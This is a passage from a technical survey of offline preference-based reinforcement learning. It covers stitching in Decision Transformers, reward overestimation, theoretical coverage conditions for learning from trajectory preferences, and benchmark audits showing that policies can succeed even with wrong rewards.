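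TD learning doesn't always perform better. When the same team withheld all rewards until the end of each hopper run, CQL scored 23 on one dataset and the Decision Transformer scored 57. CQL had to pass the final reward back through many updates, whereas the Decision Transformer's return-to-go links every step directly to the outcome.

The Decision Transformer can sometimes stitch. Chen and colleagues trained one on random walks through a graph of 20 points and asked it for short routes to a goal. With an added preference for short routes, it built 15.8% of its routes from pieces of different walks. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that some methods that learn values from complete returns, without bootstrapping, could also combine experience. In their experiments, using a larger neural network narrowed the gap between training and test tasks more than switching to TD learning did. However,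 their agents learned online in a simple grid world and did not use return-conditioned policies, so these results are only indirect evidence about the Decision Transformer. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) notes that later variants show some stitching ability, but a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still lists stitching as the central limitation of the approach.

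### One overestimated step

With a learned reward, this limitation can become an advantage. Consider a task in which every path has two steps. It starts at $s_1$ or $s_2$, passes through $s_3$ or $s_4$, and ends at $s_5$ or $s_6$. The offline dataset holds four trajectories:

- A goes from $s_1$ through $s_3$ to $s_5$.
- B goes from $s_1$ through $s_4$ to $s_6$.
- C goes from $s_2$ through $s_4$ to $s_5$.
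- D goes from $s_2$ through $s_4$ to $s_6$.

An annotator compared four pairs and correctly preferred A to B, C to B, C to A, and A to D. The learned reward is correct for A and B, but in C it assigns the second step 2 units of reward that belong to the first.

| Path | True rewards | True return | Learned rewards | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 in total | 4 | 4 in total | 4 |
| B | 1 + 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
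| C | 3 + 2 | 5 | 1 + 4 | 5 |
| D | 3 + 0 | 3 | 1 + 0 | 1 |
| Stitched: $s_1, s_4, s_5$ | 1 + 2 | 3 | 1 + 4 | 5 |

The learned reward agrees with all four labels. It gets the returns of A, B and C right and undervalues only D. But it leads TD learning to the wrong choice at $s_1$. Without discounting, the best continuation from $s_4$ appears to be worth 4, so moving from $s_1$ to $s_4$ appears to be worth $1 + 4 = 5$, more than the 4 from trajectory A. The robot therefore goes to $s_4$ and then $s_5$, and gets a true return of 3 instead of 4.

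The usual safeguards of offline learning do not reliably prevent this, because both steps of the stitched path occur in the data. IQL evaluates only recorded actions, but one of the three recordings that pass through $s_4$ continues to $s_5$. With $\tau = 0.9$, IQL gives $s_4$ a value of about 3.3, so the move from $s_1$ to $s_4$ still scores about 4.3, more than A. CQL would lower the value of continuing to $s_5$ somewhat, because that action is less common in the data than its alternative. But the size of this penalty depends on how common the action is, not on the error in its reward.

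A return-conditioned model chooses correctly here. Only A and B start at $s_1$, with learned returns of 4 and 1, so requesting a return of 4 leads to $s_3$. The model sums rewards over whole recordings, so the two errors in C cancel. Stitching can use the overestimated half of C without the half that offsets it.

Tu and colleagues use the same four paths and the same four labels to motivate their method, which combines a Decision Transformer with TD learning. In their version, they assume that the learned reward for the step from $s_4$ to $s_5$ is 3 when the true reward is 2, which is enough to make the stitched path look better than A. They describe such failures as common when a small preference dataset supplies the rewards for a large offline one, but the toy example shows only that the failure can happen.

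### Why correct labels don't rule out the error

The learned reward in the example fits the labels better than the true reward does, so minimizing the loss would select it over the true reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the total loss on the four labels is about 0.69 for the true reward and 0.43 for the learned one. The difference comes from the comparison of A with D. Because the annotator chose A, the loss is lower when A's return exceeds D's by more, and that gap is 1 under the true reward and 3 under the learned one.

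More labels of the same kind might not help. Suppose the annotator compares all six pairs and ranks every one correctly. This rules out a shift of 2 units within C, because B and D would then tie. But a shift of 1.5 units still preserves the correct order (C, A, D, B) and gives the stitched path a value of 4.5. TD learning would go wrong in the same way, even though every comparison of whole trajectories was labelled correctly.

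The missing information is the size of the differences. Because the four recordings share their steps, the return of the stitched path is

$$G(s_1,s_4,s_5) = G(B) + G(C) - G(D).$$

The return of the stitched path equals the return of B plus the return of C minus the return of D, because B and C together contain the two steps of the stitched path and the two steps of D. This is $1 + 5 - 3 = 3$ with the true returns and $1 + 5 - 1 = 5$ with the learned ones. The learned reward overvalues the stitched path by 2 because it undervalues D by 2.

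To choose between the stitched path and A, the learner needs only two differences:

$$G(s_1,s_4,s_5) - G(A) = [G(C) - G(D)] - [G(A) - G(B)] = 2 - 3 = -1.$$

One label per pair shows that C is better than D and A is better than B, but not which gap is wider. Repeated labels can reveal this if annotators sometimes err, as in the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action. Under the true reward, about 73 out of 100 annotators comparing A with D would choose A, but the learned reward predicts about 95.

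Now suppose D is missing from the data. Moving any amount of reward from one step of C to the other leaves the returns of A, B and C unchanged, so knowing those three returns exactly is not enough to work out the value of the stitched path. This example illustrates a general condition on which trajectories the data must cover.

Comparing shorter segments can prevent this error. The first step of C is truly worth 3 and the second 2, but the learned reward assigns them 1 and 4. One correct label comparing these two steps would rule out those learned values. However, the annotator would have to judge single steps, which may be hard without seeing the rest of the path.

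The labels are also consistent with the opposite situation, in which C really is worth $1 + 4$ and D is worth 1. The stitched path is then the best choice from $s_1$, with a return of 5. TD learning with the correct reward finds it, while the return-conditioned model chooses A, which returns 1 unit less. Restricting the learner to recorded trajectories therefore protects against stitching in an overestimated step, but it can also rule out a stitched path that is better. The four labels aren't enough to tell which situation the robot is in.

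Adding stitching to a return-conditioned model also makes it vulnerable to overestimates again. Yamagata and colleagues added stitching by replacing a recording's return-to-go with CQL's value estimate wherever the estimate was higher. Their method did much better than the plain Decision Transformer in the walled mazes. But on one dataset for a two-legged walker with delayed rewards, CQL overestimated the values of most states, and the score fell from 52 to 30. Making CQL more pessimistic raised the score to 47. The rewards in this experiment were correct, so the errors came from value learning, but inflated rewards could also affect the relabelled returns through CQL's value estimates.

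### Choosing the largest error

The example places the error where it does damage, and in practice the learner's search makes this likely. Suppose ten paths are equally good and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. No path is overestimated on average, but the learner picks the one with the highest estimate, and the error of that estimate averages about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. With 100 paths, it averages about 2.5 standard deviations above zero.

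Stitching makes the problem worse because it multiplies the options. If ten recordings leave the same starting point and pass through the same midpoint, a learner that can only choose among whole recordings has ten options, but one that can stitch has 100, since any first half can go with any second half. If each half has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking whole recording is overestimated by about 2.2 on average. The best-looking combination joins the most overestimated first half to the most overestimated second half, so it is overestimated by about 3.1 on average.

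The gap widens with the number of joins. If the recordings meet often enough to divide each into ten interchangeable parts, the average error is about 4.9 for the best whole recording and 15.4 for the best combination. With $n$ parts, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for the best whole recording and $n$ for the best combination.

Preference labels can widen the gap between stitching and choosing among whole recordings. They constrain the sums of rewards over segments, so an overestimate at one step often comes with an underestimate at another, as in C. In the extreme case, the errors in each recording's two halves cancel, and its total is exactly right. A learner that chooses among whole recordings then makes no error, but the stitched path is still overestimated by 3.1 on average.

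These calculations overstate the effect for most real tasks. A network's errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, so there are fewer independent chances of a large error. Real paths also differ in quality, and when one is much better than the rest, typical errors don't change the choice.

Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the Decision Transformer works without pessimism. They conjecture that TD methods go wrong because optimising a learned function exploits its inaccuracies, and their model does not explicitly optimise one. But asking for a high return also selects some actions over others, and it can favour those that succeeded by luck. In an example based on one from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Each action therefore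 accounts for half of the recorded successes. A model asked for success chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

### When underestimation also harms

The learned reward in the example also underestimates the step from $s_2$ to $s_4$, assigning it 1 when it is worth 3. This does no harm, because the robot has no other way to leave $s_2$.

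Underestimates are generally less dangerous because the learner avoids the actions they affect. If ten actions are available, a large enough overestimate of any of the nine inferior ones can make the learner choose it over the best one. An underestimate changes the choice only if it pushes the best action below another. The two errors also spread differently because TD learning updates earlier states with the highest estimated value among the available actions. This passes inflated values back but leaves out an underestimated one as long as another action's estimate is higher.

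Underestimating the best route can do just as much harm. If the learned return of A were 2.5 and every other reward were correct, the robot would choose the stitched path, whose true return is 3, and again lose 1 unit. The loss can be much larger if every successful route includes the underestimated step. Suppose a robot must pass through a narrow doorway to reach its goal, and the learned reward for doing so is so low that staying outside looks better. Stitching can't find a way around the doorway, so the robot stays outside and fails the task.

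Small underestimates at every step can also add up when the robot can end an episode early. Suppose a walking robot's true reward is 1 for each step it stays upright, but its learned reward is −0.1. Walking for 100 steps then gives a total learned reward of −10, while falling over immediately gives a total near 0. Comparisons between segments of equal length can't reveal this error, because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both segments' totals by the same amount.

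## When comparisons of whole trajectories determine the value of new ones

In the four-path example, the recorded returns determined the value of the stitched path only because trajectory D was in the data. More generally, a learned reward can get the returns of recorded trajectories right and still give the wrong value for a policy whose trajectories nobody recorded. How far a learner can trust the reward on such a policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, and theorists have disagreed about which kind of coverage matters.

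### Two measures of coverage

The usual measure is concentrability, the largest ratio between how often a target policy visits something and how often the data do. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the recordings, and let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. State-action concentrability is

$$C_{sa}(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^\mu(s,a)}.$$

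Trajectory concentrability compares the probabilities of whole trajectories $\tau$ instead:

$$C_{traj}(\pi) = \max_{\tau} \frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)}.$$

Suppose a robot crosses 20 rooms in a row. Each room has a left and a right door, and both lead to the next room. In the recordings, the robot chose every door by coin toss, while the target policy always goes left. In each room, the target policy takes the left door with probability 1 and the recorded robot took it with probability 1/2, so $C_{sa} = 2$. The recorded robot had a probability of $1/2^{20}$ of going left in all 20 rooms, so $C_{traj}$ is 1,048,576. Among 10,000 recordings, the robot takes each left door about 5,000 times, but the chance that even one recording goes left all the way is about 1%.

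$C_{sa}$ is never larger than $C_{traj}$, because visits to a state-action pair add up over all the trajectories that pass through it. The two are equal when the state contains the entire history, since each state then belongs to a single trajectory.

If someone had recorded the reward at every door, 5,000 observations of each door would be plenty. But preference labels compare whole runs, so it seems natural that the data would need to cover whole runs too.

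### A dataset whose labels are coin tosses

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that state-action coverage is not sufficient, "even when the reward function is defined over state-action pairs". A two-room version of their hard case shows why. In half of the recordings, the agent goes left and then right, and in the other half it goes right and then left. One possible reward function gives 1 for each left door, and the other gives 1 for each right door.

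| Run | Share of the data | Return if left pays | Return if right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, left | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every recorded run returns 1 under either reward. Each label is therefore a coin toss, and even a million labels would not reveal which door is rewarded. A policy that returns $x$ under one reward returns $2-x$ under the other, so it falls short of the best policy by at least 1 under at least one of them. Yet each door appears in half of the recorded runs, which gives $C_{sa} = 2$.

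Zhan and colleagues also prove a lower bound in terms of trajectory coverage. If $C_{traj}$ can be as large as $C$, then with a large number $N$ of comparisons no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$. This time the reward in the hard case depends on the whole trajectory, because the robot earns slightly more or less than usual only if it goes left every time. But every recording in that case repeats a single action throughout, so $C_{sa}$ and $C_{traj}$ are equal. The bound therefore can't show which of the two matters, and the argument against state-action coverage depends on the left-right data.

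Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite this work for the importance of trajectory concentrability. They assume it is bounded when they analyze their own algorithm, APPO.

### The opposite result for per-step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They begin with labels that give each trajectory's total reward as a number. A learner fits a per-step reward to $n$ such labels by least squares, choosing from a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ that contains the true reward. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

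$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. Trajectory concentrability does not appear. For preferences they prove a similar bound on the error in the difference between two policies' returns, with an extra factor that depends on the range of returns.

Both groups' theorems can hold because they make different assumptions about the data. Jia and colleagues assume that a single policy produced the data and chose each action from the current state alone. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories. The left-right data breaks the first assumption because the second door depends on the first, which the state does not record. If a policy of the kind Jia and colleagues assume took each door half the time, it would also produce left-left and right-right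 runs, and comparisons involving those runs would soon show which door leads to reward.

The proof rests on what Jia and colleagues call the change of trajectory measure lemma. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error of the learned reward at one step, and $f(\tau)$ the sum of these errors along a trajectory. The lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(\tau)^2] \lesssim H^3\, C_{sa}(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[f(\tau)^2].$$

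If a reward function gives nearly correct returns for recorded trajectories, it also gives nearly correct returns for a new policy, with some loss of accuracy that depends on state-action coverage and the number of steps. This is surprising because large reward errors of opposite sign can cancel within a recorded trajectory, and a new trajectory might contain one without the other.

The two-room task shows why this can't happen when the policy ignores the past. Let $X$ be the error at the first door and $Y$ the error at the second. The choice of the second door is independent of the first, so the variances add:

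$$\text{Var}(X+Y) = \text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y).$$

If the total error is close to zero in nearly every recording, both variances must be small. Each step's error is then about the same whichever door the robot takes, say +2 at the first step and −2 at the second. The learned reward is wrong at every step, but the errors cancel in every combination of doors, including any that nobody recorded. In the left-right data, however, the two errors vary together. If right doors give the reward but the learned model assigns it to left doors, the error is +1 at a left door and −1 at a right door. These errors cancel in each recording, but they would not cancel in a run that took the same door twice.

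For longer tasks, Jia and colleagues apply this reasoning at every step. They call a state good if the total error before it and the total error after it hardly vary in the data. Bad states must be rare in the data, because otherwise the errors in the recordings' returns would be large. The new policy can't visit bad states often either, because it visits no state more than $C_{sa}$ times as often as that state appears in the data. Over a whole path of good states, the errors nearly cancel.

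Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplified the proof and reduced the bound's dependence on the number of steps. Their sharper lemma bounds the square of the new policy's average error by $H\,C_{sa}(\pi)$ times the mean squared error on the recordings. In the 20-room task this factor is 40, compared with about a million from trajectory coverage. If the learned returns of recorded runs are typically off by 0.1, the sharper lemma limits the all-left policy's error to about 0.63, compared with about 102 from trajectory coverage. With two rooms both factors are 4, so the sharper lemma helps only in longer tasks.

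The condition on the data matters in practice because offline datasets often pool recordings from several people or several versions of a policy. The left-right data could come from two operators, one who always goes left and then right, and another who does the reverse. Each follows a simple rule, but the pooled data does not match any single policy that depends only on the current state. The guarantee still holds for one operator's share of the data if that share covers the target policy by itself, but neither share does in this example.

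Kang and Oh assume per-step rewards and trajectories sampled by one reference policy. This setting excludes the left-right data. Trajectory coverage is enough for their proof, but the lower bounds do not show that it is necessary in their setting.

### How the assumptions differ

The positive results for preferences differ in several other ways. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) provides the most recent of these results.

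| | Zhan and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Ren and Xie |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Any function of the whole trajectory | Sum of per-step rewards | Sum of per-step rewards |
| Source of recordings | Any distribution over trajectories | One policy that uses only the current state | One policy that uses only the current state |
| Policies the data must cover | One chosen target, which may have a memory | The best policy and any policy the learner might choose | The best policy |
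| Measure of coverage | Depends on the reward class; at most $\sqrt{C_{traj}}$ | $C_{sa}$ | $C_{sa}$ |
| Range of returns | 0 to $r_{max}$ | 0 to $V_{max}$ | 0 to $H$ |

The coverage measure of Zhan and colleagues is less demanding than their lower bounds suggest. It is the largest possible ratio of a candidate reward's error on the target policy to its error on the data. This ratio can reach $\sqrt{C_{traj}}$ when the reward class contains every function of a trajectory, but it can be far smaller for a restricted class. When rewards are per-step and the data come from one state-based policy, the lemma of Jia and colleagues limits the ratio to the order of $\sqrt{H^3 C_{sa}}$. Combining the two results gives a guarantee for learning from preferences that needs only state-action coverage of the target policy.

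All three preference bounds also depend on the range of returns. Zhan and colleagues capture this dependence with $\kappa$, the inverse of the smallest slope of the curve that turns a difference in return into a probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa$ is about 5 when returns lie between 0 and 1, and about 22,000 when they lie between 0 and 10. The number of labels in their bound grows with $\kappa^2$. Large differences in return are hard to measure because annotators almost never choose the worse trajectory. They choose it about once in 8,100 comparisons when the gap is 9 and about once in 22,000 when it is 10, so distinguishing the two gaps takes a great many labels.

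Jia and colleagues' bound contains a factor of $V_{max}e^{2V_{max}}$, and they attribute the exponential growth to the Bradley–Terry model itself. They show that state-action coverage suffices "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps, but because of this factor, the result carries over to preferences only if the range of returns stays fixed. If every additional step can add 1 to the return, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

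Zhan and colleagues show that asking annotators a different question can avoid this. If annotators compare two actions in the same state by their long-run value under the best policy, the bound depends on how much one action can change that value, which may be far less than the full range of returns. State-action coverage is then also sufficient, given a limit on how often the best action is only slightly better than another. However, annotators have to know what each action would lead to.

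### Covering the policy that the learner chooses

The bound of Jia and colleagues on $\hat J(\pi)$ holds for each policy separately, but the learner also has to choose one. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one that an offline algorithm returns after training on the learned reward. The loss splits into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = [J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)] + [\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)] + [\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)].$$

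The first part is small if the data cover the best policy, and the middle part is small if the algorithm optimises the learned reward well. The last part is the amount by which the learned reward overestimates the chosen policy's value, and it is small only if the data cover that policy too. Since nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will choose, the guarantee requires the data to cover every policy it might choose.

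Suppose the best policy goes left in some room, while the recorded runs go right only once in 1,000. The state-action coverage coefficient is about 1 for going left but 1,000 for going right, so the error bound is about 32 times larger. The learned reward for going right is based on very few labels, and if it is too high, the algorithm will go right.

Jia and colleagues point out that this requirement remains whichever offline algorithm is used, because the reward is already fixed by the time the algorithm runs. An algorithm that stays close to the recorded actions can help by limiting the policies it might choose, but it can still go wrong because of a recorded action, as in the four-path example.

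Pessimism about the reward can remove the last part of the loss. The learner keeps all candidate rewards that fit the labels nearly as well as the best one, and values each policy by the candidate that gives it the lowest return. If the true reward is among the candidates, this value can't exceed the policy's true return, so only the best policy needs coverage. Jia and colleagues prove such a result for numerical labels. Preference labels give information only about differences in return, so the learner has to value policies relative to a reference, such as the recorded behaviour. The FREEHAND algorithm of Zhan and colleagues does this.

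### The price of one label per trajectory

In June 2026, Ren and Xie worked out how much is lost by replacing a reward at every step with one label for the whole trajectory. In each round, their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), looks for a per-step reward and a value function that fit the labels, agree with each other, and rate the current policy as low as possible relative to the recorded actions. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values. After many rounds, it returns a mixture of the policies it has produced and picks one of them at random at the start of each episode.

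With numerical labels, and with reward and value classes that are rich enough, the loss is at most of the order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, OPAC thus needs about $H^4 C_{sa}(\pi^*)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Their hard case resembles the row of rooms: there is one state per step, with two actions and no chance in the movement, and $C_{sa}(\pi^*)$ is at most 2. The corresponding lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The additional factor of $H$ is therefore the price of compressing all the rewards into one number.

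The $H^{3/2}$ of Jia and colleagues cannot be compared directly with $H^2$ because the papers use different units. Jia and colleagues scale the return of a whole trajectory to lie between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1. In Ren and Xie's units, the earlier pessimistic bound becomes $H^{5/2}\sqrt{C_{sa}(\pi^*)/n}$, which corresponds to $H^5$ trajectories instead of $H^4$.

With preference labels, OPAC fits the reward using the Bradley–Terry loss and is otherwise unchanged. The bound still scales with $H^2\sqrt{C_{sa}(\pi^*)/n}$, multiplied by constants that describe the comparison model. Ren and Xie treat that model as fixed, but returns in their setting range up to $H$, so these constants may grow quickly with the length of the task. Their matching lower bound applies only to numerical labels.

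These figures are far larger than the datasets used in practice. For a task of 100 steps and a loss of a tenth of the maximum return, $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ is a million trajectories, ignoring constants, whereas the benchmarks described earlier have between 100 and 2,000 labelled pairs. The theorems don't guarantee success with so little data, but those experiments can succeed because real tasks are easier than the worst case. For example, similar states often have similar rewards.

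### When one failure ruins the run

So far the return has been a sum. Now suppose that each room has one correct door and a run succeeds only if the robot picks the correct door every time. The robot again chose at random in the recordings, so $C_{sa}$ is 2 for the correct sequence. If the return were still a sum, each label would give the number of correct doors, and the average score of runs that went left in a given room would soon show whether left was correct there. But now only about one run in $2^H$ succeeds, so nearly every label records a failure without showing which doors were wrong.

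Ren and Xie prove that any learner with $n$ trajectories can face a task of this type in which its expected loss is at least

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 - n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

Bringing the loss below 1/8 therefore takes more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, about 262,000 for 20 steps and 268 million for 30. The recorded trajectories come from a single state-based policy, so the structure of the reward alone causes the difficulty. This supports the conclusion of Zhan and colleagues for rewards that belong to the whole trajectory, although that conclusion fails for rewards summed over steps under the conditions of Jia and colleagues. Human judgements can resemble either kind of reward. For example, an annotator who rejects every clip in which a robot drops the object is applying something close to an all-or-nothing standard.

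### What the theorems assume about the labels

Each of these guarantees assumes that labels follow a known preference model applied to the true reward, and that the true reward belongs to the class the learner chooses from. The theorems also concern complete trajectories, but annotators usually see short segments that start in different states.

Random mistakes can fit within these assumptions. Zhan and colleagues allow the probability of a choice to be any known increasing function of the difference in return, and random flips at a known rate only make that function flatter. A flip rate of 0.2 multiplies $\kappa$ by about 1.7 and the number of labels in the bound by about 2.8.

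Preference labels based on regret can also do little harm if every trajectory has the same length and starting state. The learner then treats the optimal advantage as a reward. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantage function as the reward changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

The shared liking for speed is different, because the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but with a biased reward equal to the true reward plus 0.8 times the speed. If the reward class includes this biased reward, the theorems apply to it and guarantee a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Suppose one policy has a true return of 10 and a total speed of 5, while another has a true return of 8 and a total speed of 10. Their biased returns are 14 and 16, so even with perfect coverage and unlimited labels, the learner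 will choose the faster policy and lose 2 in true return.

Pessimism does not prevent this. As labels accumulate, the candidate rewards that fit them converge on the biased reward and no longer include the true one. The lowest estimate of a fast policy's return under these candidates can then be higher than its true return.

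## When a wrong reward does little harm

In theory, a learner with unlimited biased labels chooses the policy that scores best under the biased reward. On several standard benchmarks, however, offline algorithms learn good policies from rewards that contain no information about the task, and sometimes from the true reward with its sign reversed. So a good score on these benchmarks is not evidence that a method has learned the right reward or corrected a wrong one.

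### An audit with the rewards removed

Shin and colleagues tested which datasets in D4RL, a widely used benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, need an informative reward. They trained separate policies with the true reward, with zero reward at every step, and with the dataset's average reward at every step. Their main results use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those followed by higher returns than expected.

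In the table, the hopper is the one-legged robot and the halfcheetah is a two-legged runner. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, while "random" ones come from random actions. For the mazes, "umaze" and "medium" refer to size.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
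| hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 | 0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |

Degradation measures how much the score depends on the true reward. If $T$ is the score with the true reward and $A$, $Z$ and $P$ are the next three scores in the row, it is

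$$\frac{\max\left(T - \max(A,Z,P),\,0\right)}{T - \min(A,Z,P)} \times 100\%.$$

On the small maze, the best alternative to the true reward scored 56.5, a loss of 47.9 out of a possible 54.9. On hopper-medium, the average reward did slightly better than the true one, so the degradation is zero.

The paper labels $P$ "random" without defining it. $P$ is more likely the score of a policy that acts at random than of one trained on random rewards, because it is the same for all five halfcheetah datasets and for all five hopper datasets. Training on such different datasets would be very unlikely to give the same score every time.

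The percentages also depend on the formula. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the study, had the same scores but divided the loss by the size of $T$. This gives 45.9% for the small maze and raises the percentage for a dataset of random halfcheetah recordings from 20.0% to 539.1%. The contrast between the mazes and the two medium locomotion datasets holds with either formula.

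AWR's design explains part of the result. With zero rewards, it gives every recorded action the same weight and so becomes plain imitation, which does well if the recordings are good. A constant reward can still carry information when episodes differ in length. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, so a positive constant gives the highest returns to the runs that stayed upright longest. This probably explains why the average reward did so much better than zero on hopper-random.

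Other algorithms gave different results. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, which contains data recorded while a policy trained up to the medium level, the loss relative to $T$ was 4.9% for AWR but 79.6% for CQL. A low figure can also mean that the algorithm fails even with the true reward. On the medium maze, BEAR, another offline algorithm, scored 18.6 with the true reward, while the random policy scored 44.8, so BEAR's degradation was zero even though the task needs a reward.

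### Random and reversed rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested worse rewards on more datasets. They set each transition's reward to zero, to a random number between 0 and 1, or to the true reward multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer and two provably pessimistic algorithms, ATAC and PSPI. In the scores below, 100 represents an expert.

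| Dataset | Algorithm | True | True, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| hopper-medium | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-replay | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
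| halfcheetah-medium-expert | ATAC | 91.5 | n/a | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | IQL | 94.8 | n/a | 56.5 | 70.8 | 37.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | Decision Transformer | 78.8 | n/a | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

The recordings in hopper-medium have an average score of 44.3. ATAC scored more than twice that with the reward reversed, which was higher than its score with the true reward. The reward mattered much more on hopper-medium-replay and halfcheetah-medium-expert, which mix behaviour of different quality. The Decision Transformer scored about the same whatever the reward.

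A fair comparison needs the column with falls deleted, because when Li and colleagues used a wrong reward on the hopper, they also removed the transitions in which it fell. On hopper-medium-replay, this removal alone lowered IQL's score with the true reward from 61.0 to 6.1. IQL's poor scores with wrong rewards on that dataset are therefore weak evidence of how sensitive it is to the reward. The halfcheetah results don't have this problem, because falls don't end halfcheetah episodes.

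Li and colleagues also used the true return for tuning. For each dataset and each reward, they tried up to four settings of every algorithm except the Decision Transformer and kept the setting with the highest true return. Someone with only a wrong reward could not tune this way.

### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues explain the results by combining a property of the algorithms with a property of the recordings. The first is a "survival instinct", their name for a tendency of pessimistic algorithms to favour policies that stay within the support over the long run. They show that such an algorithm approximately solves

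$$\max_\pi\; V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}^{\pi}(d_0) \le 0.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the state-action pair never occurs in the data and 0 if it does. $V_c^\pi$ is the expected discounted number of steps the policy spends outside the data. It can't be negative, so the constraint means the policy must use only state-action pairs that occur in the data.

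An algorithm can keep a policy within the data without an explicit constraint. Suppose recorded rewards are never below −1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. The worst possible return for a policy that stays within the data is then −100. If the algorithm assigns a value below −100 to leaving the data, staying has the higher value whatever the recorded rewards are, and the rewards only affect the choice among policies that stay.

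Staying within the recorded data over a whole trajectory requires more than choosing a recorded action at every step. A recorded action can lead to a state where an operator stopped the recording, so there is no recorded action to take next. Plain imitation does not account for this, while a pessimistic algorithm gives such a state a low value and passes that value back to earlier steps. The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not IQL or CQL, which are common in preference-based work.

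The relevant property of the recordings is positive data bias. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with annotators, and it helps the learner. Recordings have it if every policy that stays within them and does well under the wrong reward also does well under the true one. Formally, let $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ be a set of possible wrong rewards, and let $\Pi(\tilde r,\delta)$ contain the policies that solve the constrained problem to within $\delta$. The data distribution is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased if, for every $\delta \ge 0$,

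$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi(\tilde r,\delta)} \left[V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0) - V_r^{\pi}(d_0)\right] \le \epsilon + O(\delta).$$

The left side is the furthest that any policy learned from a reward in the set could fall short of the best policy. A smaller $\epsilon$ means a stronger positive bias. If the best policy produced all the data, $\epsilon$ is zero, because following that policy is the only way to stay within the data. Poor data can also have a strong positive bias if the longer runs are the better ones.

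To estimate the bias, Li and colleagues take the lowest true return $J_{min}$ that an algorithm achieves with the three wrong rewards, and compare it with an estimate $J^*$ of the best possible return:

$$\frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{min},\,0)}.$$

With ATAC's scores and 100 as the best return, this gives about 12 for hopper-medium, 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert.

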